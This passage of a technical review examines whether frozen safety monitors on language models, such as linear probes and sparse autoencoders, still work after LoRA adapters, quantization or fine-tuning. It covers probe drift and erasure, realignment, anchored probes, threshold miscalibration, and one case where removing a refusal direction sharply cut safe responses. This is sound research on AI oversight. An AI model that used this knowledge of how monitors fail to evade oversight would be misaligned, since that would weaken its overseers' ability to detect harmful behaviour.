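The mean angle under this density is about 76.7°. The smallest is about 59° (cosine 0.515), so random subspaces would also have no angles below 20°. About 75% of random angles would exceed 70°, compared with 66% in the study. The two dictionaries are slightly closer together than random subspaces would be.

An adapter can shift a frozen probe's scores even when the change it makes to the representations aligns with the probe's direction only at chance level. A difference of length 321 that points in a random direction typically changes the score of a probe with a weight vector of length 1 by 321/√3584, or about 5.4. At block 5 the corresponding figure is 0.3. Whether 5.4 is a large change depends on how widely the probe's scores spread, which can only be measured with an actual probe.

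### Base-model SAEs on whole activations

Other researchers have tested base-model SAEs on the whole activations of models modified by methods other than LoRA, mostly full fine-tuning, which can change every weight. *What Broke & Why* (2026) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning and found that LoRA moved the weights about a seventh as far. An adapter may therefore disturb an SAE less than the SAE tests suggest.

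The usual measure is the fraction of variance that the sparse autoencoder (SAE) leaves unexplained. It needs a baseline from the original model because the fraction varies widely even between unmodified models. In *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026), official Gemma Scope SAEs left 1.1% of the variance unexplained for the unmodified Gemma 3 1B and 26.7% for the unmodified Gemma 2 2B. Pruning, which sets some of the weights to zero, raised both figures. The first two rows of the table below come from that study, and the other two come from *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?*, a student project on two publicly available fine-tuned models.

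| Model | Modification | Unexplained before | Unexplained after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | Half the weights pruned by the Wanda method | 0.011 | 0.024 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 30% of the weights pruned by the Wanda method | 0.267 | 0.283 |
| Mistral-7B | Full fine-tuning on mathematics | 0.32 | 0.42 |
| Gemma-2b | Instruction tuning, then full fine-tuning on Python | 0.03 | 11.27 |

The SAE failed on Gemma-2b, with a squared error eleven times the variance it was supposed to explain. Measuring the cosine similarity between the original and modified activations takes little compute and would have given warning of this. The similarity averaged 0.67 for Gemma-2b and 0.96 for Mistral-7B. Even so, about a tenth of the sampled Gemma features were active on much the same tokens as before, with correlations above 0.8, so a monitor on one of those features might still have worked.

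In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) found much better transfer in six pairs of base and chat models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. They trained SAEs on the base models at about 35%, 55% and 75% of the depth. Switching from ordinary text to chat text raised the unexplained variance by about 5%, more than the further 2% to 3% added by switching from the base model to the chat model.

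Even when reconstruction was good, the active features could differ. Galichin and colleagues compared the two models on identical tokens, keeping only the 13% to 17% whose activations had changed most. On those tokens, the overlap in active features (shared features divided by all features active in either model) was between 0.1 and 0.5. Their SAEs use 100 features per token, so the two models shared 18 to 67 of them.

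Their case study on refusal shows how this could mislead an engineer. In the chat version of Gemma-2-2B, they took the average difference between activations on harmful and harmless instructions as the direction that controls refusal. They then picked the 64 features that responded most to harmful instructions in the chat model, did the same in the base model, and tried to rebuild the direction from each set. The two sets shared only five features. Removing the direction rebuilt from the chat model's set cut the share of safe responses to harmful prompts from 100% to about 10%, while removing the one rebuilt from the base model's set cut it only to about 70%. All the features came from one base-model dictionary, so the dictionary contained the features needed, but tests on the base model picked out mostly the wrong ones.

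This matters most for a monitor meant to predict how the model will respond. A monitor that only has to detect harmful requests may work better, because features that don't contribute to refusal can still indicate a harmful prompt. Galichin and colleagues did not test whether the 64 base-model features still separate harmful from harmless prompts in the chat model.

Fine-tuning can change the direction of a model's activations only slightly while changing their features a lot. Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, fine-tuned all the weights of Gemma 3 1B IT separately on four tasks and compared activations before and after at three of its 26 blocks. The table gives the average before-and-after cosines at 2,000 training examples, first for the raw activations and then for the feature strengths from a frozen SAE with 262,144 features.

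| Training task | Block 7, raw | Block 7, features | Block 22, raw | Block 22, features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical inference (MultiNLI) | 0.996 | 0.874 | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| Mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.996 | 0.894 | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| Refusing harmful requests (WildJailbreak) | 0.998 | 0.898 | 0.980 | 0.707 |

When two vectors of equal length have a cosine of 0.96, the length of their difference is still 28% of the length of either one (√(2 × 0.04) ≈ 0.28). Raw activations also tend to share a large common component, which keeps their cosine high even when other components change. An SAE's offset can largely remove that common component, and its thresholds can turn a small change into a feature switching on or off. A random change of the same size would also switch some features, so the drop in the feature cosines does not prove that training targeted those features.

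Most of this may not affect a linear probe. In Chopra's experiments, one direction accounted for 68% to 89% of the variance of the difference at block 7, so a probe would register nearly all of the difference if aligned with that direction but very little if at right angles to it. Of the directions that Chopra flagged at block 22 for switching unusually many features, the largest accounted for only 17% to 33% of the variance, so the change was more spread out and more likely to affect any given probe.

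Reconstruction error also doesn't reliably predict which SAE makes the better monitor. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), SAEs trained on fine-tuned models had much lower reconstruction error than SAEs trained on base models, yet the base-model SAEs were far better at detecting machine-written text. The adapter-specific SAEs for Gemma-2-9B reduced reconstruction error by 46% to 86%, but that alone is no reason to expect them to be better monitors.

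### Which blocks carry an adapter's effect

Knowing where an adapter affects a model's computation would help an engineer choose a depth for a monitor. In *Mechanistic Insights into LoRA*, Zuo, Huang and Wang (2026) studied this with path patching, which replaces one component's output during a run and measures how much the prediction changes. They trained rank-8 adapters on the query, key and value layers of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a 24-block model, using four datasets. MLPs accounted for 58.4% of the measured effect and attention for 41.6%, even though no MLP had an adapter. Within attention, the value adapters contributed about 46%, and the query and key adapters about 27% each.

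These figures support reading the residual stream after a whole block, because a reading between attention and the MLP leaves out that block's MLP response. But most of the MLP share reflects how the base model works rather than the effect of the adapters. In a follow-up on three of the datasets, Zuo and colleagues replaced single outputs in the adapted model with outputs saved while the adapters were off. The MLP share was 62% to 64%, compared with 56% to 60% in a reference measurement without LoRA.

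The important blocks depended on the training data. For each dataset, Zuo and colleagues listed the seven blocks with the largest effect. The lists overlapped by 39.5% on average, compared with about 18% for random lists, and only the first three blocks were on all four. A provider with many adapters therefore can't identify the important blocks once and reuse the list for every adapter. However, a provider can use a residual-stream monitor at a later depth without identifying them, because the monitor receives what all the earlier blocks have added. The experiment measured changes in the probability of the model's most likely next token, so it can't show at which depth a probe would best separate harmful from harmless inputs.

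Developers may also start to place adapters differently. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Adapter Placement*, estimated how strong a training signal an adapter would receive at each possible site. Since B starts at zero, the first training step changes only B, and its gradient is (α/r)GAᵀ, where G is the gradient of the frozen weight matrix. Averaging the squared size of this gradient over the random starting values of A gives

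(α/r)² · r/(3k) · (mean squared size of G),

where k is the length of the layer's input. In Qwen3-8B, one down projection out of 252 candidate layers received 15% to 18% of the total on one of the datasets. It was in block 6, counting from 0. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the strongest site was the down projection in block 1. In both models the site was the same for all four training datasets.

A single adapter at that site did better than adapters throughout the model. On a set of general benchmarks, Llama averaged 61.8 with one adapter and 58.2 with the usual broad placement. Llama without any adapter scored 61.0, so most of the single adapter's advantage came from avoiding the drop in score that broad placement caused.

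Such a placement would be convenient for monitoring because nearly every residual-stream monitor would come after the adapter, and there would be one bottleneck to read instead of hundreds. Immediately after the adapted block, the activation difference would be exactly ΔWx, because nothing earlier has changed and the down projection writes directly to the stream. At the rank of 64 that Zhang and colleagues used, this difference would lie in a subspace of at most 64 dimensions, and later blocks would spread it further. Their measure, however, ranks the training signal before training begins, so it doesn't show where a monitor can best read the finished adapter's effect.

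The largest updates in an adapter file may not be in the blocks that matter most. In *FRAMES2LORA*, Suri, Baskar and Manocha (2026) describe a system that converts a video into a rank-16 adapter on the down projections of a model, which can then answer questions about the video without receiving it as input. When they removed the adapter from one block at a time, some early blocks with large updates mattered little, and several later blocks mattered more. Size was a better guide to importance within an adapter. When they split each adapter into 16 rank-1 parts, the four largest parts recovered about 91% of the improvement in captions, although removing the single largest part did no measurable harm.

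Suri and colleagues also measured how strongly the activation difference pointed toward the words of the correct answer. The alignment was weak in early and middle blocks and much stronger in late ones, similar to what Alabi and colleagues found with new languages. This measure compares activations only with output words, so a probe at a middle depth might still find the same information in another form.

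The evidence for early blocks is compatible with the evidence for late blocks. Early blocks can be good places to put an adapter because many later blocks act on what it adds, but for the same reason the adapter's effect on the output may become obvious only near the end of the model. A residual-stream reading taken late in the model reflects both what early adapters add and most of what the model does with it.

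Late layers include most of an adapter's effect, but a frozen monitor is at a disadvantage there because the activations have moved furthest from those it was fitted on. In Gemma-2-9B, the activation difference had the largest norm, and the adapted activations were least similar to the base model's, at the deepest block measured. In Chopra's experiments, too, the features changed most at block 22, even when the task was refusing harmful requests.

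## Whether frozen monitors still separate the classes after adaptation

The measurements so far describe how an adapter changes activations, but only the part of that change along a probe's direction affects the probe's score. Duan trained probes on a base model, froze them, updated the model and measured their AUROC again on the same prompts.

### Duan's benchmark

Duan built four monitors for each of two base models, Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. All four classify a prompt before the model answers it. The first separates harmful requests from harmless ones, and the second detects personal information. The third separates high-stakes situations from low-stakes ones, using synthetic prompts from matched templates. The fourth, which Duan calls refusal-compliance, separates unsafe requests from safe ones that sound alarming, such as a question about how to kill a Python process. Its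 labels describe the prompt, not whether the model refuses.

Each monitor had up to 1,000 labelled prompts, with 70% for training and 30% for testing. At each of six depths (blocks 4, 8, 12, 16, 20 and 24), Duan trained five linear probes on different random subsets of the training prompts. The probes read the residual stream at the last token of the prompt. Duan then ran the frozen probes on the model after each of twelve updates. Five were forms of quantization, which stores a model's numbers at lower precision. Three added a rank-16 adapter trained on general instructions, on safe behaviour or on removing personal information from text. Another three used merged copies of those adapters. The last was QLoRA, which trains an adapter (here for safety) on top of a base model quantized to 4 bits.

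Each combination of model, monitor, update, depth and probe is one cell. The full design has 2 × 4 × 12 × 6 × 5 = 2,880 cells. Three of the quantized versions existed only for Qwen, so 2,520 cells remained.

| Update | Cells | Median change in AUROC | Fell by 0.05 or more | Ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization | 840 | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA, runtime | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
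| LoRA, merged | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

The gap between quantization and adapters does not depend on the 0.05 cutoff. With cutoffs from 0.03 to 0.07, the rate for quantization stayed below 7% and the rate for every kind of adapter stayed above 35%. Adapters worsened the probes at most of the six depths, so attaching the monitor earlier or later would not have reliably avoided the problem.

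Duan's 95% confidence interval for the LoRA rate, 39.8% to 47.0%, treats the 720 cells as independent. This makes it too narrow, because the cells come from only six trained adapters, three per model, and the five probes at each depth share most of their training prompts and all of their test prompts. If all the cells for one adapter and one monitor rose or fell together, there would be 24 independent observations, and the interval would run from about 26% to 63%. That is still far above the rate for quantization. Duan also trained the safety adapter with three random seeds, and the median change in AUROC differed by at most 0.024 between seeds.

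Duan trained the QLoRA adapter only for safety, while the LoRA figure averages over three kinds of training, so the higher rate for QLoRA does not show that quantization makes adapters more damaging. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) trained LoRA and QLoRA adapters on the same refusal data, and neither kind was consistently worse for ordinary probes.

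### Which monitors failed

A third of each monitor's cells were quantized, so its overall failure rate understates the effect of adapters. The last two columns below exclude the quantized cells and are calculated from Duan's counts. The ranges allow for 16 quantized cells that also fell by 0.05 or more, none of them in the high-stakes monitor.

| Monitor | Median AUROC on base model | Fell by 0.05 or more, all updates | Fell by 0.05 or more, adapters only | Ended below 0.70, adapters only |
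|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 0.848 | 57.1% | 82–86% | 43% |
| Harmfulness | 0.946 | 35.9% | 50–54% | 6% |
| High stakes | 0.983 | 21.0% | 31% | 6% |
| Refusal-compliance | 0.993 | 7.9% | 8–12% | 0% |

Duan suggests that the presence of specific personal details may be encoded in directions along which activations vary little, where a small shift does more harm. Training on personal data cannot be the whole explanation, because the privacy probes lost 0.13 to 0.15 AUROC under each of three updates in a later test, which included safety training as well as privacy training. The privacy probes also started lower than the others, so a smaller drop would take them below 0.70.

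The refusal-compliance monitor stayed comparatively stable even when the adapter retrained the model's refusals. This is less surprising given that its labels mark whether a prompt is safe or unsafe, since a model can change how it responds to unsafe prompts and still distinguish them from safe ones. A monitor that predicts whether the model will refuse might be less stable.

AUROC understates the drop in performance for a monitor that must rarely raise false alarms. Across all updates, the harmfulness monitor's AUROC fell by a median of 0.024, but its true-positive rate at a 1% false-positive rate fell by 10 percentage points, even with the threshold reset to maintain that false-positive rate. The 10-point figure is rough because 1% of about 150 benign test prompts is one or two prompts.

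Because monitors differ so much, an engineer with many of them could first test those most likely to fail. Duan trained a model to predict the change in AUROC from information available before testing the updated model, such as the type of monitor, its depth and the probe's margins on the base model. For a family of updates missing from the training data, the predictions had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the actual changes, compared with 0.58 for a lookup table of past averages. For a new base model the advantage was small (0.67 against 0.64), and the benchmark had only two base models to learn from.

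### Runtime and merged adapters

In exact arithmetic, merging an adapter into the weights produces the same residual stream as applying it at runtime, and Duan's results fit this. The median difference in AUROC change was 0.0000 between merged cells and runtime cells with the same adapter, probe and prompts. Of the cells whose AUROC fell by 0.05 or more in either setting, 98% did so in both. The losses therefore came from the update and not from how the software applied it. An engineer who has validated a residual-stream probe on a runtime adapter has good reason to expect the same ranking after merging the adapter.

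This does not extend to hooks on the base layer or the bottleneck. Duan did not test those hooks, and merging the adapter does not preserve their readings.

Duan also did not merge the QLoRA adapter. The base model stores each weight in 4 bits, and rounding the merged weights back to 4 bits could introduce much larger errors than merging at 16 bits.

### Drift and erasure

A frozen probe can fail because the information it used has moved to another direction (drift) or because the model no longer represents it (erasure). Suppose harmful and benign activations differ on average by (2, 0) and the probe's direction is w = (1, 0), so the two classes' average scores differ by 2. If an adapter changes the difference in activations to (0, 2), the frozen probe's gap falls to 0, but a new probe with w = (0, 1) has a gap of 2. If the adapter shrinks the difference to (0, 0), a new linear probe also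 has a gap of 0.

To distinguish the two, Duan trained new probes on the adapted models' activations in 42 cells and calculated how much of the loss they recovered:

(retrained AUROC − frozen AUROC) / (base AUROC − frozen AUROC).

The median recovery was 0.981, so a probe that had fallen from 0.95 to 0.85 would return to about 0.948 after retraining. In most of these cells, the classes were still almost as easy to separate as before, but along a different direction. The median does not rule out erasure in individual cells. A retrained probe may also rely on a different cue, such as particular words, that happens to predict the same labels.

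*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) reports both recoverable and unrecoverable probe failures in much smaller models. When training simply continued, probes fell to near chance within 1,500 steps, but a linear map with an offset, fitted without labels, restored them in all nine cases. When Dingeto instead trained a model to make its activations resemble their own reconstructions from text, newly trained probes failed too, so the information was gone. The model's perplexity did not change, so an ordinary check of language quality would have missed the erasure. That training objective is unusual, so the result does not show that ordinary adapters erase information, but it does show that an engineer needs to retrain a probe to find out whether the information remains.

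### Realignment

If the information has only drifted, an engineer can map it back to where the frozen probe reads it. This procedure, called realignment, has four steps.

1. Choose a set of prompts. They need no labels.
2. Run each prompt through both the base model and the adapted model, and record the activations h and h′ at the monitor's attachment point.
3. Fit a matrix A that brings Ah′ as close as possible to h over all the pairs.
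4. In deployment, multiply each activation from the adapted model by A before passing it to the frozen probe.

The score becomes

w · (Ah′) + b = (Aᵀw) · h′ + b,

so the engineer can compute Aᵀw once and use it as the new probe direction, at no extra cost per token. The same A works for every linear probe at that attachment point, but each adapter and each attachment point needs its own. The second step requires the original base model, which for a merged adapter means a separately loaded copy.

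Duan does not specify how to fit A, so Shire and Kim tried two standard methods when they tested realignment. Ridge regression minimises

Σᵢ ‖Ah′ᵢ − hᵢ‖² + λ‖A‖²,

where λ penalises large entries in A. Without a penalty the fit would be poorly determined, because A has 3,584² or about 12.8 million entries for Qwen2.5-7B, far more than a few hundred prompts can fix. The other method, orthogonal Procrustes, allows A only to rotate or reflect the activations.

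Duan tested realignment on 216 cells, 54 for each monitor. The frozen probe needed no repair in 105 cells, and realignment repaired all 111 others: 51 for privacy, 27 for harmfulness, 24 for high-stakes and 9 for refusal-compliance. Random rotations and maps fitted to shuffled pairs made the probes much worse, so the improvement depended on matching each prompt's two activations.

The rule for success was lenient. A repair counted if it recovered at least half of the lost AUROC or raised AUROC above 0.70, so a probe that fell from 0.95 to 0.65 and returned to 0.71 would count as repaired after recovering only a fifth of its loss. The two monitors that lost the most AUROC did much better than the rule required. With the best label-free map, privacy probes reached 0.853 to 0.861 (0.855 on the base model), and harmfulness probes reached 0.954 to 0.958 (0.951 on the base model).

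Duan also reports that no repaired cell needed its scores recalibrated. That result is almost automatic because Duan measured success by AUROC, which uses no threshold. A realigned probe can still have the wrong threshold, as Shire and Kim often found. Shire and Kim also describe a concurrent study of three training stages in two other models, in which realignment closed much of the gap but sometimes levelled off below a retrained probe or did worse than the frozen one.

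In *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, Alpman and Altun (2026) moved probes between six different models and found that maps fitted by ridge regression or neural networks matched the paired activations more closely than a rotation did, but transferred the probes worse. These more flexible maps shrink some directions more than others, which can distort the direction the probe uses. However, in Dingeto's experiments on a single model before and after further training, rotation alone corrected only about half of the drift. An adapted model is closer to Dingeto's case than to transfer between different models, so a rotation may be too restrictive.

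Realignment needs no labels, but many engineers already have them. Labels for harmfulness or personal information describe the prompt, so they remain correct after the model changes. An engineer who kept the original training prompts can run them through the adapted model and train a new probe without using the base model. Alpman and Altun consider this inexpensive and usually preferable to realignment. Realignment is more useful when the labelled prompts have been deleted or cannot be shared, or when the labels describe the model's own behaviour and new ones would be costly to collect.

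### Anchored probes

Instead of repairing a probe after each update, an engineer can choose inputs for it that change less. Bakker and Louizos describe each activation u by its angles to a fixed set of reference activations, called anchors. For an anchor v, the angle is

arccos(u · v / (‖u‖‖v‖)).

With 315 anchors, the probe receives 315 angles instead of several thousand activation values. Changing an activation's length doesn't affect these angles, but rotating it does, because the anchors stay at their base-model positions.

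A local anchored probe uses the activations at one depth. In the main LoRA tests, a global anchored probe joined the activations from Duan's six depths into one vector before calculating the angles. Bakker and Louizos trained both kinds, along with standard probes, to separate the unsafe and safe prompts in XSTest, the dataset used for Duan's refusal-compliance monitor. They then trained rank-16 adapters on 256 or 512 examples to make the model refuse harmful requests. The table gives the mean change in AUROC over nine runs, in hundredths. The figures for standard and local probes also average over the six depths.

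| Model | Adapter | Examples | Standard | Local anchored | Global anchored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | QLoRA | 256 | −9.3 | −7.4 | −4.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | QLoRA | 512 | −9.8 | −7.1 | −3.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | LoRA | 256 | −9.7 | −6.8 | −3.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | LoRA | 512 | −8.0 | −4.0 | −3.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | QLoRA | 256 | −4.8 | −6.7 | −0.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | QLoRA | 512 | −5.8 | −7.5 | −1.2 |
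| Qwen2.5-7B | LoRA | 256 | −8.1 | −13.0 | −0.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | LoRA | 512 | −5.1 | −6.5 | −0.4 |

Global anchored probes lost the least in every row. Local anchored probes did better than standard probes on the smaller model but worse on the larger one, which suggests that much of the global probes' advantage comes from combining depths rather than from the anchors. The LoRA tests did not include the natural comparison, a standard probe trained on all six depths together.

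The standard probes also lost more here than Duan's results suggest. The table shows mean losses of 0.048 to 0.098, whereas the median loss for this monitor in Duan's benchmark was about 0.005 over all updates.

Bakker and Louizos also tried recomputing the anchors with the adapted model. If an adapter rotated all activations together, the angles between them would stay the same, and recomputing should help. Recomputing roughly halved the loss of local probes on the larger model, from 13.0 to 6.7 in the worst case. But it made global probes worse in all four settings with 512 examples, for example from −3.6 to −6.5 for LoRA on the smaller model. Keeping the original anchors was therefore the better option, and it is also simpler because it requires no new data after an update. However, the monitor must read six depths instead of one.

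### Transfer after heavier fine-tuning

Probes can still separate the classes after much larger updates than these. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) trained probes to detect unsafe requests on four base models with 7 to 32 billion weights, then applied them unchanged to two successors of each model, an instruction-tuned version and a reasoning model that DeepSeek had made by fine-tuning on 800,000 examples. AUROC changed by between −0.011 and +0.027 on XSTest, and by between −0.015 and +0.053 on a second set of prompts not used for training.

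The direction from the average safe activation to the average unsafe one had nevertheless rotated by 17° to 35°. A rotation of this size need not do much harm. Let d′ be the distance between the two classes' average scores, divided by the spread of scores within each class. If the scores in both classes follow normal distributions with the same spread, then

AUROC = Φ(d′/√2),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the classes are also round clouds and the successor separates them as well as the base model did, a rotation by an angle θ reduces d′ to d′ cos θ. At 30° the probe keeps 87% of the separation, and an AUROC of 0.93 falls only to about 0.90. The probes did better than this on the reasoning models, where they kept 88% to 98% of the separation available to a newly trained probe. Part of the rotation probably went into directions at right angles to the probe, which cannot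 affect its score.

The small changes in AUROC also understate the misalignment, because the successors separated the classes slightly better than the base models did, which offset part of the loss. In all eight cases, the transferred probe's AUROC was 0.006 to 0.033 lower than that of a probe trained on the successor itself.

The probes that transferred may be responding partly to wording. On the second prompt set, a text-only classifier came within 0.03 to 0.20 of the base-model probes' AUROC. Tsatsos tested full fine-tuning instead of LoRA and used raw prompts without the chat format, so the results do not show how often an adapter would break the same probes. They do show that neither the size of an update nor the angle of rotation reliably predicts whether a probe still works.

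The choice of token may matter more. Tsatsos averaged the activations of the last eight prompt tokens, while Duan read only the last. In a small additional test of 12 cells, Duan found that probes on the model's response lost 0.082 of AUROC, while probes on the prompt lost 0.030. *Represented but misread* (2026) compares base and post-trained models on the authorship of a text. Probes on the text's own tokens lost an average of at most 0.15 in d′ at any depth when transferred. At the last position, even probes trained on the post-trained model did worse than those trained on the base model in four of six model families, by as much as 0.90 in d′. Realignment would not fully recover such a loss, because some of the information is no longer linearly readable at that position.

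### Noise margins

A newly trained probe can be closer to failing after adaptation even if its accuracy is unchanged. In *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) added rank-16 adapters to the query and value layers of an early checkpoint of OLMo-2 1B, training one on fables and fairy tales, one on repeated statements such as "Stealing is wrong", and one on Darwin's writings. New probes that separated moral from neutral sentences reached almost the same best accuracy on all three models (0.740, 0.750 and 0.750).

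Reblitz-Richardson next added random noise to the activations until each probe's accuracy fell to 0.6, where 0.5 is chance. Adjusted for the typical size of the activations at each depth, the average noise level required was 1.37 for the model trained on repeated statements, and 1.75 and 1.87 for the other two. The repeated-statements model's activations were about 10% smaller, so the same amount of noise disrupted them more, and adjusting for this removed about two-thirds of the original difference. The 95% confidence interval for the remaining difference between the fables and the repeated statements was 0.01 to 0.91, which barely excludes zero.

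The evidence is therefore weak, and it comes from one small model early in training. If the effect is real, a probe could pass an accuracy test on two different adapters but fail on only one of them after a further small change, such as quantization or the addition of another adapter.

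## Whether frozen alarm thresholds still hold after adaptation

An update that shifts every score equally leaves AUROC unchanged but can multiply false alarms, as in the earlier example with nine prompts. How much the number of false alarms changes depends on the direction of the shift and how strict the threshold is.

Suppose a probe's scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, averaging 0 for benign prompts and 3 for harmful ones. A threshold of 2.33 then flags 1% of benign prompts and 75% of harmful ones. The table shows how these rates change if an update shifts every score by the same amount and the threshold stays fixed.

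| Change in every score | AUROC | False positives | True positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.983 | 1.0% | 75% |
| Up by 1 | 0.983 | 9.2% | 95% |
| Down by 1 | 0.983 | 0.04% | 37% |

The upward shift makes false alarms nine times as common, and the downward shift halves the share of harmful prompts that the probe catches. False alarms increase proportionally more at strict thresholds than at loose ones. With a threshold set for 5% false positives, the same upward shift raises the rate about fivefold, to 26%. False alarms can also increase when the average score stays the same. If the standard deviation of the benign scores grows from 1 to 1.3, the false-positive rate at the original threshold rises from 1% to 3.7%.

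*Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence* (Varshney, 2026) reports a similar test on artificial data. A uniform shift did not change AUROC, but it lowered accuracy at the fixed threshold from 73.5% to 55.0%, not far above guessing.

### Public model updates

Shire and Kim measured how often this happens in practice. They set each threshold to flag 1% of benign prompts on the old model, and counted it as failed if the false-positive rate on the new model at least doubled or fell by at least half. In their 18 comparisons between public models, the rate at least doubled in ten and fell by at least half in one. The largest rise was the one described earlier, from 1.01% to 15.12%.

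In all ten cases with more false alarms, the probe also caught more harmful prompts. The exception was the update from version 0.1 to 0.2 of Mistral-7B-Instruct, after which the probe caught 36.5% of harmful prompts, down from 73.8%. AUROC barely changed, falling from 0.978 to 0.973. An engineer who tracked only AUROC could not have told that anything had changed, let alone whether the monitor had become too strict or too lenient.

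Comparing the models' activations wouldn't have helped much either. Between Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, the similarity measure CKA was at least 0.993 at every layer tested, but the false-positive rate roughly tripled.

### Controlled LoRA runs

Public updates change many things at once, so Shire and Kim also trained their own rank-16 adapters on the attention and MLP layers of Mistral-7B v0.1. They used one corpus of general instructions (Alpaca) and two for safety training (HH-harmless and PKU-SafeRLHF), and trained on each for 25, 100 and 400 steps. Before training, the adapters left the activations identical to the base model's, so the changes below come from training.

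They then tested frozen probes at 17 layers on Aegis 2.0, a dataset of harmful and benign prompts. Their measure of threshold error is

|ln(false-positive rate / target rate)|,

averaged over the layers. An error of 0 means the rate is on target, 0.69 means it has doubled or halved, and 2.30 means it is off by a factor of ten. The ranges in the table cover 95% of 1,000 random splits of the benign prompts into a set for choosing the threshold and a set for testing it.

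| Training data | Steps | Threshold error | False-positive rate at the worst layer | Worst layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 25 | 0.25–0.85 | 0.7–2.6% | 10 |
| Alpaca | 100 | 0.16–0.63 | 0.6–2.4% | 14 |
| Alpaca | 400 | 0.20–0.77 | 0.7–2.6% | 14 |
| HH-harmless | 25 | 2.46–2.76 | 29–39% | 14 |
| HH-harmless | 100 | 1.67–2.10 | 8.9–15.2% | 24 |
| HH-harmless | 400 | 1.58–2.02 | 9.8–14.7% | 30 |
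| PKU-SafeRLHF | 25 | 2.11–2.54 | 16.7–26.0% | 18 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 100 | 1.24–1.78 | 8.4–12.7% | 32 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 400 | 1.59–2.06 | 9.8–14.9% | 30 |

On average, the safety adapters' error was 5.4 to 7.0 times that of the general adapter trained for the same number of steps. Because the measure is logarithmic, the gap in actual rates is wider than these ratios. At 25 steps, the average error corresponds to a rate that is off by a factor of about 10 for PKU-SafeRLHF and 1.6 for Alpaca.

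Much of Alpaca's error may be sampling noise. With 1,000 benign prompts and a 1% target, only about ten prompts lie above the threshold, so the threshold depends heavily on which prompts are in the set. Measuring the rate on 2,000 other prompts adds more noise. These two sources of noise would produce an error of roughly 0.3 even without an update, and Alpaca's averages were between 0.31 and 0.45. With more benign prompts, the safety adapters' error would probably be an even larger multiple of Alpaca's.

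The error was largest at 25 steps for all three corpora, although Shire and Kim had predicted that longer training would do more damage. They don't explain why, but a provider can't assume that the threshold still holds after an adapter has been trained only briefly.

The next table shows how the average benign activation moved at layer 12, the layer chosen for the probe. Shire and Kim measured each of the 4,096 activation values in its own standard deviations, so a shift of length 59 means a typical value moved by about 0.9 standard deviations. Multiplying the length by the cosine gives the part of the shift that changes the score.

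| Training data | Steps | Length of shift | Cosine with probe direction | Shift along probe | Change in true-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 25 | 28.9 | −0.001 | −0.04 | +3.9 points |
| Alpaca | 100 | 17.5 | −0.001 | −0.02 | +3.4 |
| Alpaca | 400 | 16.1 | −0.003 | −0.05 | +2.9 |
| HH-harmless | 25 | 59.0 | 0.059 | 3.5 | +37.5 |
| HH-harmless | 100 | 27.2 | 0.049 | 1.3 | +22.0 |
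| HH-harmless | 400 | 23.3 | 0.057 | 1.3 | +21.3 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 25 | 51.2 | 0.041 | 2.1 | +27.4 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 100 | 22.3 | 0.035 | 0.8 | +10.5 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 400 | 25.1 | 0.046 | 1.2 | +19.0 |

Every shift was nearly perpendicular to the probe, but the safety adapters' cosines with the probe were about three to five times the average size for a random direction (0.012), while Alpaca's were well below that average. At 25 steps, the PKU-SafeRLHF shift was 1.8 times as long as Alpaca's and its cosine was about thirty times as large, so direction affected movement along the probe far more than length did.

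Shire and Kim suggest that safety training moves benign prompts toward the side of the probe that indicates harm, though they haven't shown that this is the cause. Harmful prompts seem to have moved the same way, since detection rose most in the safety adapters with the largest benign shift along the probe. This resembles the uniform upward shift in the made-up example, which would leave AUROC unchanged. AUROC did change little, by a median of about −0.009 over the nine runs and by −0.047 at worst.

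The results have two main limits. First, each condition had only one training run, all with the same random seed, so the ranges don't show how much another run might differ. Second, by 400 steps, the HH-harmless adapter had trained on conversations containing 763 of the evaluation prompts, including 7.9% of the benign Aegis prompts. Its error still exceeded Alpaca's after the researchers removed these prompts. They found no exact copies in the PKU-SafeRLHF or Alpaca training data, though they couldn't rule out paraphrases, so the comparison between those two is more reliable.

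### Estimating the new false-positive rate

An engineer can look for a failed threshold without any new labels by running the old benign prompts through the adapted model. The simplest method is to count how many now score above the threshold. Shire and Kim's estimated-rate check instead uses the mean and standard deviation of all the benign scores, and treats the scores as normally distributed. If T is the threshold, μ₀ and σ₀ are the mean and standard deviation before the update, and μ₁ and σ₁ are those after it, the estimated change in the false-positive rate is

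G = [1 − Φ((T − μ₁)/σ₁)] / [1 − Φ((T − μ₀)/σ₀)],

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The check raises an alarm if G is at least 2 or at most 0.5.

Suppose the threshold is 1 and the benign scores have a mean of −4 and a standard deviation of 2. The threshold is 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and 0.62% of a normal distribution lies beyond that point. After an adapter raises the mean to −3 and the standard deviation to 2.2, the threshold is only 1.82 standard deviations above the mean, with 3.45% beyond it. G is 3.45/0.62, or about 5.6, so the check raises an alarm. If the engineer set the threshold for 1% false positives, the new rate is probably near 5.6%. The estimate of 0.62% for the old model is too low because real scores aren't exactly normal, but taking a ratio cancels some of that error.

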